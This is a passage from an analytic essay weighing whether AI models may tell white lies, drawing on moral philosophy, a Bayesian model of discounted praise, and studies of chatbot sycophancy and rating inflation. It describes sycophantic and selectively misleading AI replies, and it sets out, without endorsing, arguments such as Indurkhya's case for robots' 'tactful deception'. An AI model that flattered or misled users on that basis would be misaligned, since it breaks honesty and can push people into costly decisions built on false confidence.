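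One honest response is to ask people how much they want to hear. Anthropic suggests this for someone who wants to talk about a difficult diagnosis without learning how likely the treatment is to succeed. But asking can itself reveal that the news is bad. In *Ethical Aspects of Faking Emotions in Chatbots and Social Robots*, Indurkhya (2023) imagines Karen, a woman in her nineties who asks her companion robot whether her cancer test results have arrived. They have, and she may have only a few weeks to live. The robot could say that the results are in and ask whether she would like to hear them now or wait until someone is with her. She will soon learn what this question means if the robot asks it only when the news is bad, but if it asks after every test, she can put off the news without having already guessed it. So this tact works best as a fixed habit, which a machine can probably keep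 more reliably than a worried relative.

### The hardest case: dementia

A woman with advanced dementia asks when her husband, who died nine years ago, will be home. If her carer tells her that he died, she may grieve as if hearing it for the first time, then forget and ask again. If she asks three times a day, this would happen about a thousand times a year. If the carer says "He's at work", she may settle down.

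Most of the usual arguments for honesty are weak here. She can't plan around the truth or get used to it, and she probably won't discover the lie and lose trust in the carer. A husband's death is hardly minor, so this isn't strictly a white lie, but it is the strongest example of the kindness people have in mind when they defend white lies.

Tact can help even here. The carer can say "You're missing him. How did you two meet?", which is honest as long as it doesn't suggest that he is alive. It may also meet her need better than a made-up errand, because a woman who hears that her husband will be back at six may spend the evening waiting at the window. But some patients will keep asking where their husbands are. The carer then has to either lie or tell them about the death and put them through the loss again, and it is hard to believe that telling them is kinder.

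A defender of strict honesty can weaken this objection in several ways. The woman may have said while she was well that she would want such reassurance. That would matter under Anthropic's rules, which define deception partly by whether people have consented, or would consent, to the false belief. Her consent wouldn't settle the matter, since Claude is also supposed to sincerely assert only what it believes. But Anthropic adds that these rules are for its general-access models and that some of its specialised models don't fully fit them. A robot in a dementia ward could therefore follow a different rule from a public chatbot. The chatbot usually can't tell whether the person asking has dementia, and the same false answer would be cruel to a confused widow who is going to recover.

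The case is a good argument against banning every comforting falsehood. It does little to help either side of the argument about scale, because it supports the human carer's lie about as strongly as the robot's.

### Can selective emphasis mislead as much as a lie?

Tact can mislead, and the people who use it may not feel that they are lying. In *Truth and Investment*, DePaulo and Bell (1996) had people discuss paintings with artists, some of whom cared personally about the work. They urged some participants to be honest and others to be polite. Whatever the instructions, the artists did not get completely honest feedback about paintings they cared about. Participants stonewalled, piled up misleading evidence and implied that they liked the work without saying so. An artist who concluded that they liked it was as mistaken as one who had heard a lie.

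This sort of evasion is tempting because it feels better than lying. *Deceptive Communication*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, describes an experiment in which people with a conflict of interest preferred evading the truth to lying directly, especially when they could evade it by telling only part of it. When people try to replace white lies with tact, some of that tact is likely to turn into partial truth.

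Indurkhya recommends what he calls "tactful deception" by robots. In one of his examples, a driver makes an obscene gesture at a nervous motorist, whose companion robot lies and says the man was pointing to his sunroof. In another, a robot helps Jane learn to walk again after a skiing accident. She is discouraged, and the plainly honest robot tells her that she is 10% slower than the day before. The tactful one says, "You are doing great! Your posture is 5% better than yesterday." Even if her posture has improved, this reply hides the fact that she is walking more slowly. Indurkhya doesn't consider a reply to Jane that admits the slower pace and then encourages her, such as "You were slower today, but your posture was better, and one slow day doesn't mean you won't walk normally."

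Anthropic's rules prohibit selective emphasis that creates a false impression, yet in the pet example Anthropic recommends choosing what to emphasise. The two are consistent if the test is what the listener ends up believing about the question they asked. The pet's owner, told that hindsight makes things clearer, can still understand that earlier treatment might have helped. But the poet who hears only about his favourite line may conclude that the poem is ready for Saturday.

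Misunderstanding also affects the calculation. In the earlier example, the lie gave the poet 6 units of pleasure and the tactful reply gave 4. Suppose the 4 is an average, because half of all poets understand the tactful reply and get 3 units while the other half mistake it for a compliment and get 5. The lie then gives 3 more units than a tactful reply the poet understands, instead of 2, so the break-even point moves from 1 bad outcome in 75 to 1 in 50. If a study found tact nearly as comforting as lying, researchers would therefore also need to ask listeners what they thought the speaker had meant, because some of the comfort might have come from a false belief.

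### Does an AI need white lies less than people do?

There are good reasons to think an assistant can be tactful without lying more easily than a person can. People often have to answer immediately and face to face, and a pause or a frown can reveal what they think before they have found a kind way to say it. An assistant can work out a careful reply without showing the user a first reaction. It can also go through a weak poem line by line looking for something good without getting bored, and as far as anyone knows, it has no embarrassment of its own to avoid.

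Evans and colleagues think people would find it very hard to avoid every careless falsehood, including white lies. They note that even scientists and lawyers who have trained for years to speak accurately in court still make mistakes. AI systems might eventually avoid such falsehoods more consistently. Evans and colleagues add that people's right to lie may deserve more protection than a machine's, partly because it helps people keep their privacy.

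If the assistant is better at tact than a person, its white lies add less comfort beyond what an honest reply would give. Suppose a friend at the party can think of an honest reply that gives 2 units of comfort, while an assistant can think of one that gives 4. "It's lovely" gives 6 from either of them, and such a lie does 3 units of harm on average. The friend's lie adds 4 units of comfort, for a net good of 1, while the assistant's adds only 2, for a net harm of 1. The assistant's skill, rather than its scale, would then justify a stricter rule, even if it only ever spoke to one poet.

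The assumption about skill can be challenged, though. A friend who knew the dog can say what a good life it had, and can stay for the evening. A chatbot can offer only words, and it often knows nothing about the user beyond the last few messages. Its tact may also become less effective with repetition. Someone who has shown it twenty poems and heard each time about "the strongest line" will learn that this means the rest is weak, and may start to find the kindness irritating. An assistant could delay this by making true comments that apply only to the poem it is discussing, as a good teacher does.

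## Do harms count for more than comforts?

Even if a white lie comforts people only a little more than honest tact does, we still have to weigh that extra comfort against the harm. In most of the arithmetic so far, we have counted a unit of harm and a unit of comfort equally. Many philosophers would object that it is more important not to hurt people than to please them. If they are right, a white lie that seems worthwhile when the two count equally might still be wrong.

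### Torturers and drops of water

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that tiny harms matter when there are enough of them. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of a thousand torturers turns a switch a thousand times on his own victim. The victim can't notice the difference any single turn makes, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once for each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone noticeably worse off. Parfit thinks these Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they used to.

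His companion case is about benefits. A thousand wounded men lie in the desert, terribly thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the water will be divided equally among the men. One pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, which he won't notice if he is already getting at least a tenth of a pint. If unnoticeable effects didn't matter, nobody would have a reason to add a pint after the first hundred, and the men would stay thirsty.

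Parfit's principles for the two cases are almost the same, except that one concerns suffering and the other benefit. So anyone who cites the torturers to show that a developer mustn't ignore ten million small harms has as much reason not to ignore ten million small comforts. This is a general form of the symmetry objection.

Neither case is much like a white lie, because the small effects add up in the same people. Each victim ends up in severe pain, and each wounded man gets a whole pint of water. An assistant that tells ten million poets one white lie each may not greatly harm or benefit anyone. It resembles the torturers of the Bad Old Days only when it flatters the same user repeatedly.

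In another of Parfit's cases, which fits better, only one torturer comes to work one morning, and the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses the button once, which adds an unnoticeable amount of pain for each of a thousand people. Parfit is inclined to think that this Single Torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, and he calls their belief "not implausible". In *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, McMahan (2021) considers harms that are small but noticeable, as the harms of white lies often are. He suggests that someone about to inflict such a harm on each of a large number of people could sometimes be liable to be killed in their defence, which would be hard to explain if these harms never added up to anything serious. So it is at least controversial whether small harms to different people amount to a grave wrong.

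Parfit also argues that we shouldn't ignore small risks that someone will take many times. Most of us can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. But if each part of a nuclear reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there are many reactors with many parts, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. Similarly, a developer has to consider risks that a friend can ignore.

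If we count the small chance that a white lie will ruin someone, we must also count the small chance that a true answer will. In *What's Wrong With Lying?*, Korsgaard repeats a story she heard from a doctor about a colleague who told a patient that he had a terrible illness and would probably die. The patient went home and killed himself, and the colleague resolved not to tell patients such things again.

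### Does extra weight on harm favour honesty?

The water in Parfit's example relieves the men's suffering, so his two cases suggest that relieving suffering counts as much as causing it. They don't show whether pleasure counts as much as pain.

Seana Shiffrin (1999), in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, argues that avoiding harm matters more than conferring benefit. She imagines a rich man who flies over an island and drops pieces of gold, each worth millions of dollars, as gifts to the islanders. One piece breaks an islander's arm. The islander is better off overall, but Shiffrin thinks the rich man has wronged him by injuring him without his consent to give him a pure benefit, meaning a good that doesn't remove or prevent any harm. By contrast, a rescuer may break an unconscious man's arm if that is the only way to save him from a greater harm.

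False praise for a poem can be like the gold. If a tactful, honest reply would have left the poet content, the lie only adds some pleasure, which seems a poor reason to expose him to a loss he never agreed to risk. But falsely telling a grieving pet owner that nothing could have been done is more like the rescue, because it relieves pain.

The distress caused by a true remark is also a harm, so giving harm more weight makes some white lies look better. In the earlier example, the average white lie gave 2 units of extra comfort and did 1.5 units of harm. The table shows how the net value of such a lie depends on how much of the comfort is avoided distress rather than added pleasure.

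| What the 2 units of comfort consist of | Harm and pleasure count equally | Harm counts one and a half times | Only harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of pleasure | +0.5 | −0.25 | −1.5 |
| 1 of pleasure, 1 of distress avoided | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2 of distress avoided | +0.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 |

Giving harm extra weight never turns the gain in the bottom row into a loss, because the weight applies equally to the distress the lie prevents and the harm it does. The extra weight helps the case for strict honesty only when much of the comfort is pleasure the listener could easily have done without.

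The last column is the strong form of negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering and that pleasure counts for nothing. (Weaker forms just give suffering more weight.) This view contains no special objection to lying, though it may seem to support strict honesty. A negative utilitarian who wrote an assistant's rules would forbid it to tell a cheerful poet "It's lovely" if there was any risk of harm, but would require it to lie to the pet owner if that led to less suffering in the long run.

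What we count as a harm also matters. A poet who believes false praise may never learn to write better poems, which is probably the most common downside of a white lie about a poem. But this is arguably a missed benefit rather than a harm. If so, people who think harms matter more than benefits would have to give it less weight, which makes trivial white lies easier to defend.

Perhaps harms count for more when the assistant helps to cause them. Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it, so that pushing someone into a river is worse than failing to pull him out. An assistant whose praise leads a poet to pay for five hundred copies has helped to cause his loss, whereas one that refuses to tell the pet owner a comforting lie only fails to relieve existing grief. The distinction therefore favours honesty when people are upset before they ask, but it supports honesty much less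 when the answer itself upsets them. Criticising the poet's rhymes is as much an act as praising them, and it would cause distress he didn't already feel.

A defender of strict honesty can reply that the poet, by asking, accepted some risk of disappointment but didn't agree to risk his money on false praise. This is a good reason to treat the two harms differently, but it rests on consent rather than on any general rule that harms outweigh benefits. It is also an equally good objection to a friend's lie.

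### One ruined user and a million pleased ones

Suppose an assistant tells a million people that their business ideas are brilliant when they are not. Nearly all of them enjoy the praise and don't act on it, but one woman spends her savings on her idea and loses everything. If each lie gives 2 units of extra comfort and her loss is 100,000 units, the net gain is 1.9 million units. Many people will feel that adding up units is the wrong way to decide, because nobody would have missed 2 units of comfort very much.

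T. M. Scanlon discusses a similar case in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on a technician named Jones at a television station, and he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match for a great many viewers. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him however many people are watching, because we should compare objections one person at a time, and no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as Jones's.

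But if we compare people only one at a time, it is hard to explain why we should save five lives rather than one. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, argues that Scanlon's solution to this problem fails. Zhang proposes that numbers should count in some conflicts, such as lives against lives, but not in others, such as a life against headaches. Alex Voorhoeve defends a view of this kind in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). On his view, smaller claims can add up against a larger one only if each is serious enough to be relevant to it. Enough people facing the loss of a limb might outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people with headaches could.

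Alastair Norcross denies that there is any such limit. Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, argues that most of us are already committed to letting headaches outweigh a death:

1. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since on average five of them would die.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that they each have a moderate headache for a day.
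3. Therefore it is better that one person die than that five million people each have the headache.

People who drive to a shop for painkillers seem to accept something like the second step, since driving carries a small risk of death.

In *Comparing harms* (1997), Norcross argued that enough lesser harms can outweigh any harm, and compared this with our refusal to lower speed limits even when it would save lives. Carlson replies in *Aggregating harms* (2008) that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption and that the speed-limit analogy is dubious. One way to argue for a view like Norcross's is to go from a death to a larger number of slightly lesser harms, then to a still larger number of slightly lesser ones, and so on down to headaches. But the chain might never reach headaches, because the harms could shrink by less and less at each step.

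The argument about risk applies to white lies because nobody knows in advance which user will be ruined. Each of the million people has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100,000 units, an average loss of a tenth of a unit, in return for 2 units of comfort. Many of them might accept that trade, although the assistant couldn't ask them without making the praise less comforting.

Someone who sides with the ruined woman will say that good odds beforehand don't remove her complaint. On this view, scale can matter. If each white lie has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining someone, a person who tells 5,000 in a lifetime has about a 1 in 200 chance of ruining anybody. An assistant that tells 10 million will almost certainly ruin someone, and will ruin ten people on average. It doesn't seem absurd to excuse a habit that will probably ruin nobody but condemn one that will almost certainly ruin somebody,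 if the only benefit is a little pleasure for everyone else.

This version of the scale argument has two weaknesses. First, car makers can also be nearly certain that some of their customers will die on trips they took for convenience, yet few people think the companies should therefore stop selling cars. Second, if an assistant gives 10 million honest answers, a few may also lead to disaster, as in Korsgaard's story about the doctor. Both policies would then cause grave harms, and we would have to ask which causes more.

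The limit on adding up small benefits also undercuts the simplest version of the scale argument. If a million small pleasures can't add up to something as serious as the loss of one person's savings, a million missed lessons about rhyme can't either. So if a white lie would save one frightened person from a serious harm, someone who accepts the limit can't object that the same habit of reassurance would leave a million poets slightly worse at poetry. When small harms compete only with small comforts, the limit still lets us add up both, so the result again depends on which is larger on average.

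A defender of strict honesty can therefore use the limit to argue against lies that carry a small risk of grave harm, but must then give up the claim that many trivial harms add up to a grave one. This argument is fairly strong against lies about business ideas and worrying moles. It is much weaker against lies about birthday poems, unless the assistant can't tell which poems someone is about to spend money on.

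### Objections that do not depend on totals

Immanuel Kant thought lying is wrong even when it does good. One of his central principles is that we must never treat people merely as means. Korsgaard explains in *The Right to Lie* (1986) why this rules out deception. People can assent to what someone is doing to them only if they know what it is and have some power over it. A lie works only if the listener doesn't know it is a lie, so the listener cannot assent to it.

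Suppose a man asks for a loan and falsely promises to repay it next week. The lender knows he is lying but gives him the money anyway because she wants him to have it. Korsgaard thinks that even this lender hasn't accepted his false promise. She has given him a present, and perhaps pretended to believe him. Similarly, a poet who realises that "It's lovely" is a white lie may be grateful for the kindness, but he can't accept the remark as praise.

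For Korsgaard, the lie isn't excused even if the poet would have agreed to it. She compares the liar to someone who steals your voter registration card and then says he voted for the candidate you preferred, when he has still taken the decision away from you. Her standard is stricter than Anthropic's definition of deception, which makes some allowance for what people would consent to.

Korsgaard also doesn't think consent in advance solves the problem. A patient can ask her doctor not to tell her if she is dying, but she is then agreeing to remain uninformed, not to be deceived. If she later asks whether she is dying, she can't be sure the doctor's answer is true.

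A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might say that lying to people for their own good is usually wrong because people are usually the best judges of their own good. Korsgaard finds this unconvincing. If there are facts about what makes a life go well, some people will probably know more about them than others, and these experts could then justifiably lie to everyone else. An AI system might eventually be a better judge than most of its users. The consequentialist's reason for honesty would then weaken as the system improved, but the Kantian reason would not, because it rests on each person's right to make decisions about her own life, whether or not she makes them well.

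Korsgaard thinks people may lie to adults for their own good only when they would be justified in using force, and she denies that we may choose "a deluded pleasure" for someone over "an honest grief". She thinks the doctor in the story drew the wrong lesson, because it was up to the patient to decide how to face his illness, though she grants that the news may have left him unable to decide rationally. She makes exceptions for severely incapacitated people, which would probably cover the woman with advanced dementia, and for lies meant to encourage children about how well they have done something.

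Kant may have been less certain about polite lies. He describes an author who asks a reader, "How do you like my work?", and who will take the slightest hesitation as an insult. Kant doesn't say whether the reader may tell the author what he wants to hear. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a website where philosophers answer questions from the public, thinks Kant would have said no if he had been convinced that such a lie was wrong. But Kant elsewhere denies that any white lie is excusable, so concluding much from his silence is risky.

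The Kantian objection also applies to some kinds of tact. Korsgaard lists several everyday temptations that conflict with Kant's ideal of frankness, such as emphasizing something to be sure of getting the reaction we want. An assistant that praises the line about the grandmother's hands to show the poet how to improve the rest is appealing to his reason. If it picks that line because praise will keep him from asking about the others, it is trying to manage him, even though it has said nothing false. Someone who relies on Kant to rule out white lies may therefore have to give up some of the honest comfort that was supposed to replace them.

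Another of Kant's tests is whether a lie would still achieve its purpose if everyone in the same situation told it. False praise would fail, because if everyone praised every poem, nobody would believe the praise. The test is hypothetical, so even a single lie to one friend fails it. It may look like a scale argument because an assistant that most poets consult comes closer than any individual to making false praise universal.

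Kant also thought that liars violate a duty to themselves, which would apply to an AI system only if it can have such duties. The objection about assent applies either way, because it concerns the listener, who is just as deceived by a machine as by a person.

If that objection succeeds, it forbids the poet's sister to tell the white lie once, just as it forbids an assistant to tell it ten million times. A Kantian could still forgive the sister more readily, because her brother's question caught her by surprise and she was embarrassed, while a developer has plenty of time to think about its rules. But a developer with only a hundred users would have just as much time.

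## Does the comfort survive when people know the policy?

"It's lovely" pleases a poet mainly because he thinks the speaker means it, so it may comfort him much less once he knows that the assistant praises every poem. A human flatterer has this problem only with people who know her well, but an assistant with millions of users could have it with nearly everyone, because users compare answers, journalists test chatbots and developers publish their rules. Researchers have also begun to measure overpraise. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), for instance, presents a method for scoring the praise in a model's replies sentence by sentence. If comfort fades as people learn about the policy, the symmetry objection is much weaker.

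An early source for this worry is *Lying* (1978), by the philosopher Sissela Bok. According to WWURA's review of the book, Bok thinks human relations rest on some trust in what people say, and that liars want to be free riders who enjoy the benefits of lying without the risk that others will lie to them. Her fifth chapter considers white lies and, according to EBSCO's summary, finds limits in both absolutism, which forbids every lie, and utilitarianism, which judges a lie by its consequences. She also thinks people count too many lies as white. One of her examples, in The New York Review of Books, is a lie told without reflection.

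False praise free rides on sincere praise. If nine out of ten compliments that a poet hears are sincere, he will probably take the tenth as sincere too. A friend who adds one false compliment hardly changes that proportion. But an assistant that supplies most of the feedback poets get largely determines the proportion, so other people's sincere compliments do less to make its false ones believable.

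### A model of discounted praise

Suppose that a share *p* of users have good work. The assistant praises all of the good work and a share *w* of the bad work, and tells everyone else the truth. A user who knows this, and has no other evidence about his own poem, should respond to praise by believing that the poem is good with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*w*).

The fraction is the share of users who get praise and deserve it, divided by the share who get any praise.

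If a poet's comfort is proportional to his belief that his poem is good, a poet who is sure has 1 unit and one who thinks the odds are even has half a unit. The table shows what happens to 100 poets, 40 of whom have written good poems.

| Share of bad poems praised (*w*) | Belief after hearing praise | Comfort of the 40 with good poems | Comfort of the 60 with bad poems | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
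| 0 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 23 | 17 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The total is the same in every row because average comfort is the share of poets who get praise, *p* + (1 − *p*)*w*, multiplied by the belief that praise gives them. That belief is *p* divided by the same share, so the product is always *p*, which is 0.4 here. Each lie still comforts the poet who hears it, but the policy reduces the comfort of truthfully praised poets by the same total amount.

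An objector might welcome this transfer of comfort from good poets to bad ones, since good poets may get recognition elsewhere and bad ones may need kind words more. But nobody consulted the good poets, and one with little confidence may need the praise as much as anyone.

The model also assumes that everyone knows *p* and *w* and reasons perfectly. Real users know at most that an assistant tends to flatter, and many will still believe its praise of their own poem.

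### Is it kinder to leave people unsure?

A better answer for the objector is that bad news may hurt more than good news pleases. Suppose a poet's comfort is the square root of the probability he gives to his poem being good. If that probability is 0.4, his comfort is about 0.63. Learning that the poem is good would raise his comfort by 0.37, while learning that it is bad would lower it by 0.63. Average comfort is now 0.40 if the assistant never lies, 0.53 if it praises half the bad poems and 0.63 if it praises them all. In this case, lying raises average comfort even when everybody knows the policy.

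But the assistant can be vague without lying. When it praises every poem, a poet learns nothing from the praise and still believes that his poem has a 0.4 chance of being good. If the assistant never gave verdicts, he would believe the same thing and have the same 0.63 units, without being lied to. When *w* is 0.5, an odd but honest policy would work similarly. The assistant could tell 30 of the poets with bad poems the truth and decline to judge the other 70 poems, including all the good ones. Poets who knew this and got no verdict would put their chances at 0.57, just as they would after hearing the unreliable praise.

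The objector may reply, probably rightly, that "I'd rather not judge" feels colder than "It's lovely", even to someone who draws the same conclusion from both. But then the extra comfort comes from the wording rather than from what the poet believes about his poem, and honest replies can be warm too.

Economists call the general theory Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. *Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (2020) describes the theory's setup, in which a sender commits to a policy for revealing information, and a receiver updates his beliefs and then acts on them. Because the receiver knows the policy, his updated beliefs must average out to what he believed at the start. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives this as the only constraint on the sender. In the poem example the average is always 0.4, but the sender can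 still choose how widely to spread beliefs around it.

The best spread depends on the curve that relates belief to comfort. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender's best average payoff lies on the curve's concave envelope, which is like a string stretched tightly over the top of the curve. If comfort is the square root of belief, the string follows the curve and revealing nothing is best. If the curve is a straight line, all policies tie. If comfort is the square of belief, the string runs straight from one end of the curve to the other and full honesty is best. Average comfort then falls from 0.40 to 0.23 to 0.16 as *w* rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1. This curve may fit a poet who is deciding whether to enter a competition, since an uncertain answer isn't much use to her.

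The theory is more favourable to lying when people act only if their confidence reaches some threshold. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, recall its classic example, in which a prosecutor raises the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Similarly, suppose that 40 in 100 poets have written a good poem, and that each will read his aloud only if he thinks it at least as likely to be good as bad. With an honest assistant, 40 will read. If the assistant also praises two-thirds of the bad poems, 80 will read, because a praised poem then has an even chance of being good. If it praises everything, nobody will. So a moderate amount of lying gets the most poets to read, even when they know the policy. But half of the 80 are reading bad poems, and the assistant could again produce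 the same beliefs without lying, by selectively staying silent.

White lies also do less direct harm when people know the policy. If everyone knows that the assistant praises everything, a poet who wants at least an even chance of success won't rely on its praise when deciding whether to pay for five hundred copies. The loss is instead to the 40 poets whose books deserved printing, who now can't learn that from the assistant. So a critic of white lies can't count the comfort as if users discount the praise and then count the harm as if they believe it.

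### What happened to five-star ratings

Online ratings show what can happen when most verdicts are kind. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers rate the freelancers they hire. The share of freelancers getting a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Employers' written comments also became warmer, which suggests some of the work had improved, but the researchers estimate that more than half the increase in scores was inflation. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

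For a time, the platform also asked employers for private feedback that neither the freelancer nor future employers would see. About 15% said they probably or definitely would not hire the freelancer again, but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who said "definitely not" in private, 28.4% publicly gave at least four stars.

A later change in the platform's rules helps to test whether these employers were simply afraid of angry freelancers. After ten months, the platform began to publish the private ratings in batches, so a freelancer usually couldn't tell which employer had given which score. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, but the ratings began to rise at once, while the tone of the written comments changed only a little. Filippas and colleagues attribute the rise to employers not wanting to harm freelancers' prospects. The inflated ratings were therefore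 rather like white lies, although the people they misled were other employers.

The ratings also show a harm that the poem model leaves out. When nearly everyone gets five stars, four stars seem insulting, and on Uber and Lyft anything less than five already counts as bad. An employer who would once have given four stars now has a reason to give five, which raises the average further and makes the next four-star rating more hurtful. If an assistant calls every poem lovely, "It's good" from a teacher could similarly start to sound like criticism. White lies would then make it harder for everyone else to be both honest and tactful, an effect that comparing one lie with one honest reply would miss.

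The comparison has limits. Ratings drifted upwards because thousands of employers responded to one another, whereas a developer can try to hold *w* steady. The researchers also didn't measure how much pleasure freelancers took in five-star ratings, so their data are good evidence that kind verdicts become less informative, but only indirect evidence that they become less comforting.

### Flattery that people see through

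In the model, praise is only information, but people don't always respond to it that way. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. The people who got flattery knew that it had nothing to do with how well they had done, but they still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those who got generic feedback. In the model, this is like knowing that *w* is 1, so the praise should not have changed their opinion of their work.

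People who received sincere praise responded much like those who received flattery. But with roughly 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it doesn't show that insincere praise works as well as sincere praise. A computer that complimented its users was also a novelty in 1997. Someone who has had a thousand compliments from a chatbot may respond differently.

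Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found that flattery had a lasting effect even when the flatterer had an obvious motive. According to a summary by their university, HKUST (2010), they showed people a leaflet from a department store that complimented their fashion sense. People who had only five seconds to answer each question judged the store more favourably than people who could take their time. In another experiment, participants chose between coupons for this store and for one that hadn't flattered them. The share who picked the flattering store was 54% when they chose immediately and 80% when they chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta argue that people consciously correct for obvious flattery, but that their first warm reaction outlasts the correction.

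The coupons show how much people liked the flatterer, but not how much good the flattery did them. Customers may not benefit from warming to a store for no good reason, even though the store does. In another experiment in the series, the flattery had no effect on people who had first written about one of their own good qualities. This suggests that flattery people can see through appeals mostly to those who need reassurance, who are also the people defenders of white lies most want to comfort.

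### Do chatbot users discount praise?

People can recognise a flattering chatbot when researchers ask. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than restrained ones (by 2.32 standard deviations). But many users may not think about flattery unprompted. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports on three experiments in which participants thought sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and disagreeable ones were highly biased.

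Open compliments may be easier to discount than quiet agreement. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment in which people discussed self-driving cars with a chatbot. They became more sceptical when it both adopted their opinions and complimented them. This may partly reassure critics who worry that users will believe "It's lovely", but it also means the phrase is likely to stop comforting them.

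A more direct test is to tell people about the flattery beforehand. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Some participants saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and made it seem a little less objective, but they felt about as understood, validated and cared for as people who saw no warning.

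The comfort survived a plain statement of the chatbot's tendency, which seems to support the objector. But the warning didn't clearly reduce people's belief that they were in the right, or make them more willing to apologise and make amends. Their false confidence seems to have survived too, though the results are compatible with a small reduction in it. The banner also said only that the chatbot "may" validate people, which is much weaker than knowing that it praises every poem it's given.

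Strong flattery can put people off even when nobody has warned them about it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, about matters such as investing and sharing money. For each decision, participants had no chatbot, an ordinary one or one prompted to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination, and the gap for the more sycophantic one was 59 points. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already offer about as much validation as users like.

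*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) studied conversations about opinions. Participants rated an "objective" chatbot below an ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust, on five-point scales. They also rated it below two sycophantic versions for respect and satisfaction. If the objective chatbot also seemed colder, part of this gap could be due to a lack of tact, but the result still suggests that developers can't count on users to be grateful for honesty.

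*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) draws on posts about ChatGPT, including some by users who discovered its flattery for themselves. Some users thought its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. Some who realised that their confidence rested on flattery lost motivation and began to doubt their work. The poem model leaves out this second reaction, because its poets never regret having believed the praise. Other users valued the validation, and some credited it with improving their mental health. Such posts don't show how common each reaction is.

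Even a perfectly rational user may not discount praise enough if she has to infer *w* from the assistant's replies. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic learned to discount one that flattered them most of the time. But when 10% to 50% of its replies were sycophantic, they became nearly certain of something false more often than they did with an impartial chatbot. These informed users were even more vulnerable when the chatbot could only select true facts than when it could invent them, probably because selection is harder to detect. So an assistant that is usually honest and only occasionally tells a white lie may still comfort users who know its policy, but it can also still mislead them.

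### Which listeners still gain?

Users who don't know the policy gain the most comfort. Suppose half of all users know that the assistant praises every poem, and the other half believe whatever it says. If *p*, the probability that a poem is good, is 0.4 and comfort is proportional to belief, average comfort is 0.7, compared with 0.4 under honesty. The informed users gain nothing on average. The whole increase goes to uninformed users with bad poems, who are now certain their poems are good. They are also the users most likely to pay to have their poems printed. If 90% of users know the policy, average comfort falls to 0.46.

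This gives defenders of strict honesty a way to connect comfort with scale, because the more widely people use an assistant, the more of them are likely to hear how it behaves. But the connection is loose, since comfort falls as the share of users who know the policy rises, regardless of the number of lies. A popular assistant could go on comforting its users for a long time if they pay no attention to news about AI.

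Users who know the policy can benefit too, if kind words please them whether or not they believe them. The experiments on flattery suggest that these are mostly people who feel unsure of themselves. They benefit most clearly when they have no decision to make, like the poet who reads in five minutes and can't use the truth. It is less clear how much of this benefit requires a lie. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes a study in which people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI system. But with accurate labels, they felt equally heard by AI systems and by humans. Supportive words can evidently keep much of their value after people learn something unflattering about their source, and those words need not be false.

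White lies could also become a formula. The New York Review of Books mentions "yours sincerely" at the end of a letter, which softens social relations although few people would take it literally. If users came to hear "It's lovely" the same way, poets with bad poems would still get a friendly response and would have little reason to order five hundred copies. The phrase would then hardly be a lie, and would be close to the pleasantries that OpenAI already permits. But a poet with a good poem would hear the same formula, whereas an honest assistant could have told her the poem was good, and she would have had reason to believe it.

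## Do the costs to trust grow faster than the number of lies?

A white lie comforts one listener, but all of an assistant's users rely on the same assistant, so one discovered lie can lower the value of many true statements. A woman who hears that the assistant flatters poets about their work, for example, may start to doubt what it says about a mole on her skin. This is the most promising way to show that the harms of white lies grow faster than the benefits, and Anthropic alludes to it in its remark about a "repeated game".

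### How fast could the damage grow?

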